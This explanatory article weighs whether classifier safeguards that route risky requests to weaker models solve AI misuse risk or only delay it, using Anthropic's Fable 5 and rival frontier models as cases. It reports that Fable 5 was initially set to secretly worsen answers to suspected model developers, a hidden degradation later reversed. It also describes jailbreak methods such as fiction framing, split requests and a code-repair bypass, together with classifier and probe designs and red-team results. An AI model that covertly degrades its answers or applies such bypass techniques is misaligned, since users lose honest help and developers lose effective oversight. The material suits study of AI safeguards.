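# Do classifier safeguards solve AI misuse risk or only delay it? The arguments over routing risky requests to weaker models

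## How classifiers and fallback routing limit a frontier model

AI developers sell access to general-purpose models that write software, analyse documents and help with scientific research. In 2026 the strongest of these, which the industry calls frontier models, became so good at hacking and research biology that their developers judged some of these skills too dangerous to offer to everyone. Several companies released the models anyway, with automated filters meant to catch requests for the dangerous skills. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began having a weaker model answer the requests its filter catches. Critics say this only postpones the harm, because attackers will get round the filters and other developers' models will soon have the same skills. Defenders argue that it lets nearly everyone use the best model available while keeping its dangerous skills blocked.

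### The terms

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use an AI system to do damage, such as a gang that uses a model to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The term excludes accidents and harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

The risk a model adds depends on its uplift, the help it gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already provide. In a 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If an attacker had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same output today would give an attacker no uplift, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

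Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that one skill serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A scan that helps a company find security holes in its own code would also help an attacker find them. In a harder case from biology, Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this kind of virus as a carrier. The model beat specialised protein software without any explicit training for the task, and Anthropic noted that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

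A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests, answers or both and flags those in a restricted category. A false positive is a permissible request that it flags. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, written in launch week, describes how the reporter typed "What is protein?" and was routed to the weaker model. The question went through about a day later. A false negative is a restricted request that the classifier misses, such as a request for malware that an attacker splits into five innocent-looking parts. A developer who worries more about false negatives than false positives can add a safety margin, which means deliberately blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A student's question about how to list a company's publicly reachable servers might fall within that margin.

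A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for attack code as a scene in a novel. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, than about narrow ones, which may unlock only a single answer.

These safeguards depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, and can leave out the classifier.

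### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing group.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which Anthropic can lift one area at a time. Glasswing members get the model with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. When no classifier fires, the public gets effectively the performance of Mythos 5. By Anthropic's early count, this was the case in more than 95% of sessions.

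Fable 5 still has its hacking ability when the classifiers are in place. Understanding AI wrote at the time that, without its safeguards, the model hacks as well as Mythos does. An attacker who defeats the classifiers can use that full ability, which is why much of the dispute is about how reliable the classifiers are.

At launch, Anthropic announced classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the practice of training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. In biology and chemistry, earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

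Anthropic initially treated a fourth area, frontier language model development, differently. On page 13 of the technical document that accompanied the launch, it disclosed that it would worsen Fable 5's answers to people who appeared to be doing this work, and that this "will not be visible to the user". Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers. By the evening after the launch, Anthropic had reversed this policy, and it now openly routes these requests to a weaker model, as it does in the other three areas.

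Distillation and model-building don't fit neatly into the category of misuse, since the people Anthropic has in mind are mostly competitors. Anthropic argues that copied abilities could reach the public without safeguards. That may be right, but the company also has a clear commercial interest in the restriction.

### The path of a request

When a programmer pastes a function into Fable 5 and asks why it crashes on an empty list, the classifiers run on the request, as they do on every other. According to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, whose October 2026 version also covers the successor Fable 5.1, they check everything the model reads: the typed message, stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A flag can therefore come from text the user never wrote. In this case the classifiers flag nothing,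 because debugging counts as benign, and Fable 5 answers.

Suppose someone asks for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in a mail server to take control of it. A classifier flags the request and stops Fable 5 either before it starts answering or partway through. (Anthropic bills the two cases differently, so the checks evidently continue while the model is answering.) The system then re-runs the request on a weaker fallback model in the same conversation. At launch, this was Claude Opus 4.8 in every area. By October 2026, Opus 4.8 still handled the cyber requests, while the newer Opus 5 handled biology, chemistry and the life sciences.

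The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation history.

The person asking for an exploit may still not get an answer, because Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. A user with a legitimate defensive purpose can then apply to a verification programme. Switching is on by default, but users can turn it off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. For software companies that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, fallback is off by default, so a flagged request is blocked unless the company has set one up.

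Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. It also charges for requests in biology, distillation and model-building that it blocks before any output, saying that its false positive rates are lowest in those areas. Cybersecurity is not among them, so by the company's own account its classifiers wrongly flag harmless requests more often in the area where Fable 5's abilities caused the most alarm.

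Routing prevents harm only if the classifier catches the risky request and the fallback model is too weak to give dangerous help. Whether the fallback is weak enough can change as models improve. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback in biology, it gave more capable help to anyone whose request triggers the classifier, whatever their intent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but still falls short of Fable 5 on the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk.

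Anthropic has since extended the design to lower models in its range. On Opus 5.5, dual-use biology requests fall back to Opus 5, and exploit-writing requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Exploit-writing requests on Opus 5 also fall back to Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 is the safe substitute for biology even though it is too capable to answer in cybersecurity. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning of Opus 5.5 or Opus 5 outright instead of routing them to a substitute.

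### The four cyber categories

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale after a temporary suspension, it published a four-category list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not stop.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software, moving stolen data out | Block all of it |
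| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (staged break-ins with the owner's consent), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find, scanning publicly reachable systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as safety margin |
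| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The prohibited category covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that the sorting is rough, since defenders also regularly practise some of these activities, such as evading detection. In the high-risk category, attackers and defenders do the same things, and the difference is who does them and with whose permission. The third category overlaps heavily with the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

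Anthropic judges the risk of flaw-finding by comparing Fable 5 with other available models. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, the search is high-risk and the classifier should stop it. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help when many models can find the flaw, because it believes defenders gain more from such knowledge than attackers do. By these definitions, a rival's new model can move a request from the first category to the second even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

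Much computer crime falls outside the four categories. The cyber classifiers do not cover fraud without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or bypassing "prove you are human" tests, though separate classifiers cover some of this.

### How routing differs from other restrictions

Fallback routing is easy to confuse with several other methods, and the differences matter for what each can promise.

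In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests, so the safeguard is part of the same system that has the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, observes in its survey of safeguards that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Someone who can retrain the model may undo the safeguard with a few dozen harmful examples. Fable 5 combines refusal training with a classifier, a separate system that an attacker also has to get past.

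A developer can also use the same classifier to block a request outright, so that the user gets no answer. The Forum lists blocking among the common responses to a flag, along with altering the answer, ending the session, human review and, in severe cases, a report to law enforcement. Routing is milder than any of these, so a developer can set a wide safety margin, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though of lower quality.

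A restricted release, such as Mythos Preview, limits who may use the model at all. The public gets no help from the model, and the safety of the release depends on which members are chosen and how well they guard their access.

The most fundamental safeguard is to remove the capability itself. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. If this worked, a jailbreak would have nothing to unlock. The Forum is sceptical for now, because a model may rebuild the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects, or a user may supply it in the prompt. A model that knew nothing about pathogens would also be of little use to people who develop vaccines. Developers therefore rely more on safeguards that they add after training.

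### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, including refusal training. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a second check determines whether it may continue. Every conversation also passes through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower reasoning model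 sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks it if it is high-risk, whereas Fable 5 would hand over to Opus. The safeguards also refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safeguards restrict the model's skill without removing it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's looser setting for authorised defensive work. OpenAI ran these tests to see how much useful defensive work the safeguards let through, so the low figure is weak evidence of how well they would withstand someone trying to trick them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

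Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it first to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, whose access Kovacs (2026) describes as "guardrail-free" in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google wanted to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, and it designed the model to refuse requests that could aid cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists training, runtime safeguards, action against abusive accounts, and trusted access through Fairwind as protections.

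After a short restricted stage, Google opened the model to paying developers and subscribers worldwide on 13 October, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Fairwind members keep a version with specialised cyber capabilities, and The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google plans to admit hundreds more partners to the programme.

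## What "delaying" and "solving" misuse risk can mean

Critics who say that classifiers only delay the harm may be predicting that attackers will bypass the classifier, that somebody will release an equally capable model without safeguards, or that the fallback model will itself become dangerous. Each could happen without the others. "Solve" is also ambiguous. If a defender means only that Fable 5 does little damage while it is on the market, a critic doesn't contradict that claim by replying that open models will catch up next year.

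### Three predictions behind "it only delays"

The most immediate of these worries is that people will bypass the safeguards. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people got past Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks within days of its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes all the bypasses Anthropic knew of at the end of June as minor, because they reached into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous requests, without unlocking the core harmful behaviour. Both accounts can be true, so critics who predict bypasses also have to say how much those bypasses will unlock.

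The catch-up prediction is that other models will soon match the safeguarded one, so nobody will need to defeat its classifier. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, argued that any such ban "only serves to delay the problem", because we should assume that other leading developers are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year. The same reasoning applies to a classifier, which has no effect on other developers' models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the lag for open models at only a few months. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and tells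 governments to prepare for a world in which everyone runs a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why catching up is so hard to prevent. A policy can aim at the frontier, meaning the strongest models at the moment, or at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training the strongest model costs more and more, so few companies can do it and a government can watch them. But the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares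 this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Misuse risk mostly concerns fixed capabilities, because a model that can take down a power grid remains dangerous after a stronger one comes out.

The fallback model could become dangerous even without a classifier bypass or a rival model, because Anthropic generally uses its next-most-capable model as the fallback, and that model improves with each generation. Opus 5.5, the successor to the current biology fallback, improved enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so it could not serve as an unrestricted fallback in that field.

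Anthropic has kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity requests. When Fable 5 came back on sale, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge asked whether usable AI capability might now stay at the level of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, if every better model has to fall back to that level. A developer can upgrade the fallback model, which gives attackers more help, or keep the old one, which leaves legitimate users with an ageing model whenever the classifier wrongly flags a request.

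### Three standards for "solved"

By the strictest standard, a safeguard solves misuse risk only if nobody ever does harm with the model. Anthropic doesn't claim to meet this standard. At launch it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible", and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* adds that someone will probably find one eventually.

The government came close to applying the strict standard in June. According to *AI #173*, a newsletter issue published a week into the suspension, the administration would let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had fixed one particular bypass. Users asked the model to repair the security flaws in a codebase, and the repairs revealed what the flaws had been. *AI #173* called a fix impossible, arguing that a model either can write secure code or can't. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its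 own count, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restriction. "Impossible" was therefore too strong, but the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, and it still doesn't block every attempt.

A more modest standard is that the risk stays acceptable for as long as the model is on sale. Anthropic aims to meet it by making the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. In its June statement, Anthropic said that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of "existing models already deployed across the industry". But if rivals release more dangerous models, Fable 5 could become more dangerous too and still be comparable to them. It's reasonable to judge one company by how much danger its model adds, but that measure wouldn't change if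 the total danger doubled.

The third possible standard is that risk stays acceptable permanently, even after the capability has spread to models that nobody controls. No classifier can achieve this alone. Bernardi and colleagues argue that measures such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs become less effective as more developers become able to train strong models. They want society to adapt as well, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread. For example, a company can prepare for AI-written phishing emails by training its staff to spot them and letting only a few employees open its most sensitive files. A classifier can help by giving people time to adapt, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Schneier also thinks a delay could be useful if the world used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no institution capable of organising that.

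### The two arguments as premises

The argument that routing only delays harm has four premises:

- D1. Attackers will get past the classifier at least some of the time.
- D2. Before long, someone will release an equally capable model without effective safeguards.
- D3. The fallback model will improve until it gives dangerous help itself.
- D4. When attackers get the capability in any of these ways, it will still do serious harm, because the world will not have adapted.
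- Conclusion: routing postpones the harm without preventing it.

Critics rarely state D4, but the conclusion depends on it. D1, D2 and D3 are alternatives, so only one of them has to be true. Even with a perfect classifier and a harmless fallback, D2 and D4 would be enough to support the conclusion.

The argument for routing also has four:

- R1. A classifier can catch most requests in which the frontier model would give dangerous uplift, and leave most legitimate work alone.
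- R2. The fallback gives an attacker little that other available tools don't.
- R3. Bypasses are narrow, or so slow and costly that the developer can stop them before they lead to serious harm.
- R4. Without routing, the public would not get the frontier model at all for the time being.
- Conclusion: routing gives most users the frontier model while keeping misuse risk acceptable for as long as the model is on sale.

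For R2, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The blogger thezvi puts R4 most bluntly in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." On this view, a user who resents being routed to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time.

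Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts a length of time on R4, estimating that holding the model back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By that estimate, routing gives the public access weeks or months earlier. If the critics are right, it also postpones attackers' access by a period that may not be much longer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm attackers could do in the meantime.

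Few of the premises contradict each other outright:

| Premises | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|
| D1 (some bypasses) and R3 (narrow, slow or costly ones) | Only if the bypasses are broad and cheap, or last long enough for serious harm |
| D2 (an equal unrestricted model) and the routing premises | No. D2 sets the date on which routing stops helping |
| D3 (a dangerous fallback) and R2 (a fallback that adds little) | Yes, if the fallback outruns the unrestricted models; otherwise no |
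| D4 (no adaptation) and the routing premises | No. The routing argument makes no claim about what happens afterwards |

D2 even supports R2, because someone who can already use a strong open model gains less from the fallback model. The sooner open models catch up, the less the fallback matters, so critics who predict that open models will catch up weaken their own argument that the fallback is dangerous.

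The two conclusions are also compatible. Someone could accept all eight premises, with D1 and D3 in their milder forms, and think that routing is worth doing now but will stop working later. The sharper disagreements are about how bad the bypasses are and whether R1 is true. None of the delay premises counts against R1, but the complaint in *AI #173* does, because a classifier can't separate two uses of a skill if both begin with the same request. A critic can also reject R4 and argue that Anthropic should have limited the model to vetted defenders for longer.

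### The attacker's best tool

A simple model shows how the predictions interact. At any time t, a rational attacker uses the strongest tool available:

A(t) = max{ W(t), U(t), J(t) }

Here A is the ability of the attacker's best tool, W is the ability of the weaker fallback model, and U is the ability of the best unrestricted model. J is the ability a jailbreak unlocks in the frontier model, or zero if no jailbreak works.

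J can be far below the frontier model's full ability. The June suspension followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, J was no higher than W or U, and the bypass did not change A. However, Anthropic ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

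In this invented example, hacking ability is scored in points, and an attacker without expert help needs a 100-point model to shut down a hospital's network. A 100-point frontier model goes on sale on day 0, with a classifier that routes risky requests to an 80-point fallback model. The best open model starts at 70 points and climbs steadily to 100 on day 180. Attackers find bypasses on days 30, 90 and 150, each of which unlocks the frontier model's full ability, and the developer fixes each one in 5 days.

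| Day | Fallback | Best open model | Attacker's best tool without a bypass | With a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 100 |
| 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| 150 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 180 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Attackers can shut down the hospital on 15 of the first 180 days. They could have done so on all 180 days without a classifier, and on none if the developer had withheld the model. From day 180, the classifier no longer provides any protection because anyone can download an equally capable model, but it still flags harmless requests.

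The timing of a bypass matters too. A bypass on day 30 gives attackers 20 points more than their next best tool, while one on day 150 gives them only 5 more. The open model overtakes the fallback on day 60, and from then on the developer could improve the fallback to match the open model without helping attackers.

Fifteen days is a twelfth of the original exposure, but the harm may not fall by the same proportion. A ransomware gang that needs the model's help with every victim loses most of its working time. Someone who needs a single pathogen design may get it in one afternoon, and still has it after the developer repairs the bypass. The 15-day figure also depends on quick repairs. If each took 30 days, the exposure would be 90 days, half the original.

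U also depends on the harness, the ordinary program code that steers a model and gives it tools. Much of a system's ability comes from this code. Schneier describes how a Prague company used a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few Anthropic cyber results that outsiders could verify. A better harness could therefore bring day 180 forward without anyone training a new model.

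Now suppose the developer releases a 130-point model on day 180 and a 160-point model on day 360, each with a new classifier, while open models stay 180 days behind. Each classifier covers a gap that starts at 30 points and closes just as the next model arrives. The developer can repeat this indefinitely and always keep its newest abilities behind a safeguard, but the level open to everyone still rises from 70 to 100 and then to 130. The attack on the hospital takes 100 points, so it has been within anyone's reach since day 180, and no later classifier changes that.

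Some people argue that this doesn't matter much, because defenders with the newest model can hold off attackers with an older one. If so, the 30-point lead is what counts, and renewed safeguards preserve it. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It also requires defenders to be able to use the stronger model. If the hospital's own security staff ask for a penetration test, the classifier sends their request to the fallback too, unless they have trusted access.

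### Some hard cases

A safeguard that someone always breaks eventually, but only after weeks of skilled work, fails the no-harm standard, yet it is roughly what Anthropic says it is trying to build. Whether it keeps risk acceptable depends on the attacker. Weeks of work may deter a criminal who can find easier victims, but a state can fund that work. In explaining its biology safeguards, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The same safeguard could therefore be good enough against ordinary cybercrime but far too weak for biology.

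A classifier that flags everything has the opposite fault. It prevents misuse of the frontier model by preventing all use, so the developer might as well not have released the model. Fable 5's classifier was initially close to this in biology. Anthropic narrowed it in August, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, but still described the model as unusable for professional biology research. For biologists, the early release was much closer to a withheld model than to the trade-off in the routing argument.

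A classifier can also work perfectly without making the hospital any safer. If an attacker uses the open model to shut down the hospital on day 181, the frontier developer can truthfully say that its own model did no harm and that the risk from it stayed acceptable while it was deployed.

A delay can also last until the threat has passed. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, suggests opening Mythos 5 first to Glasswing members, then to all security teams as programmers harden key software, and eventually to the public with light safeguards. Suppose that by day 180 the hospital has closed every hole a 100-point model can find. When the equally capable open model arrives, it can't get in. D4 is false in this case, and a temporary safeguard has helped produce lasting protection, although the people who repaired the software deserve much of the credit. The protection lasts until a stronger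 model finds holes that the first one missed, or the hospital installs new software with new flaws.

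## How well classifiers hold against deliberate bypass

The hospital example assumed that attackers find a complete bypass every two months and that the developer fixes each one in five days. Both numbers are invented, and the case for routing depends heavily on the real ones. The evidence so far mostly supports the critics' premise that skilled people eventually beat every classifier, but doing so now takes many hours of work instead of minutes. By September 2026, neither Anthropic nor the outside testers whose results it published had reported a bypass that unlocks Fable 5's full hacking ability.

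### How Anthropic builds a classifier

Fable 5's filters follow a design that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, so the test results come from the company that sells the protected models.

Training starts with a constitution, a written description of the content the classifier should allow and the content it should restrict. In chemistry, for example, it might allow questions about how nerve agents affect the body and restrict questions about how to make them. A language model then generates example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. To cover a new danger, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for examples of real misuse.

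According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company began with a collection of exchanges that broke its rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. It added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, then attacks generated by automated red-teamers (programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses). It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps on its own, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

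The 2025 design used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The second evaluated the answer without the request, so it could pass text that looked harmless on its own but not alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation. It checks the request first, then each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model produces them, and it can stop an answer partway through. This change increased the compute the safeguard uses by half.

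To save compute, the researchers run a lightweight check on all traffic and pass whatever looks suspicious to a more compute-intensive check. A flag from the first check only triggers the second, so the first can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe turns them into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

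p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model.

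A single odd token could trip such a probe, so during training the researchers average its score over 16 consecutive tokens. They also had to deal with labels that apply only to whole conversations. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless paragraph about pesticides, after which one turns to making nerve agents. The shared paragraph has the label "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would teach the probe to rate it 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore weight each token by its current score:

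w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Here, z_t is the averaged score at token t, and the sum is over all tokens in the conversation. A token with a score of +3 gets about 400 times as much weight as one with −3. So the pesticide paragraph has almost no influence on training, and the probe can rate it harmless until the conversation changes.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Together they catch more than either does alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Fable 5's cyber safeguards have the same layout, with a probe on all traffic followed by a language model that factors in the probe's result.

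### What paid attackers achieved

Anthropic paid outside participants to attack four versions of the system. Each participant had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. A strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

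| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Strategies that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100%) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
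| Probe, then exchange classifier (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final version needs about a fortieth of the computing of the plain exchange classifier, making it practical for a developer to check every request.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the separate classifiers' success rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time. The final version is probably harder to beat, but these tests can't show by how much.

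The zero in the third row covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside it did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in more than half a million attempts. A bounty that ends with no universal jailbreak shows that its participants didn't find one in the hours they spent, and better attackers may still succeed. For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak after about 1,736 hours of work, which is most of a year for one person working full time. They do report one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

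A successful bypass can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while using two attacks that had worked against the older design. The model normally scored 74.2%, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker using either method would therefore get a much weaker assistant than the one the developer is guarding. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the large gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that does less damage.

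The final version refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, in a trial on a month of real traffic. The paper mainly compares this with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. But when the researchers measured their own build of the older design, it refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. All these rates are for a narrow filter for weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers cover a much broader range of requests with a wider safety margin, and at launch they triggered in up to 5% of sessions. Anthropic has shown that it can make a strong, unobtrusive filter that is cheap to run for a narrow subject, but it hasn't yet shown this for hacking, where legitimate and harmful requests are much more alike.

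### The record across the industry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the broadest experience of breaking these systems. Summarising the institute's first two years of results, the UK government said that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Davies, in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the steepest increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the red-teamers still succeeded every time.

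Davies also compared how capable models are with how well they resist jailbreaks and found almost no relationship, with capability explaining only about a tenth of the variation. He attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards. This gives no reason to expect a stronger model to be harder to jailbreak without that work, or to assume that safeguards must weaken as models improve.

The institute later found a universal jailbreak for a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many steps.

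This strongly supports D1, the premise that attackers will get past the classifier at least some of the time. Computer scientists have also argued on theoretical grounds that no filter much weaker than the model it guards can catch every harmful request. The evidence is less conclusive on R3, the defenders' premise that bypasses are narrow, slow or costly. Seven hours is a great improvement on ten minutes, but a determined criminal could easily spend a working day on a bypass. These figures come from experts, though, and most criminals would need longer.

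### Fable 5 before its release

In one of its pre-launch tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic did not disguise the requests. The test used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 steps on average, so the model often did some work on the task before the classifiers stopped it. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 gained full control of the software using more than half of the flaws.

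That result shows that the classifiers recognise the subject, but testing their resistance to deliberate bypass requires an opponent. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against the model for up to 400 turns. The attacker succeeded on some short, simple tasks, although less often than with earlier models. Anthropic had not seen it succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

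In what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and released the model anyway. An unfinished attack is hard to weigh, but AISI has a long record of finishing them. Its result suggests that the model was less safe from the best attackers than the bounty's 1,000 hours had indicated.

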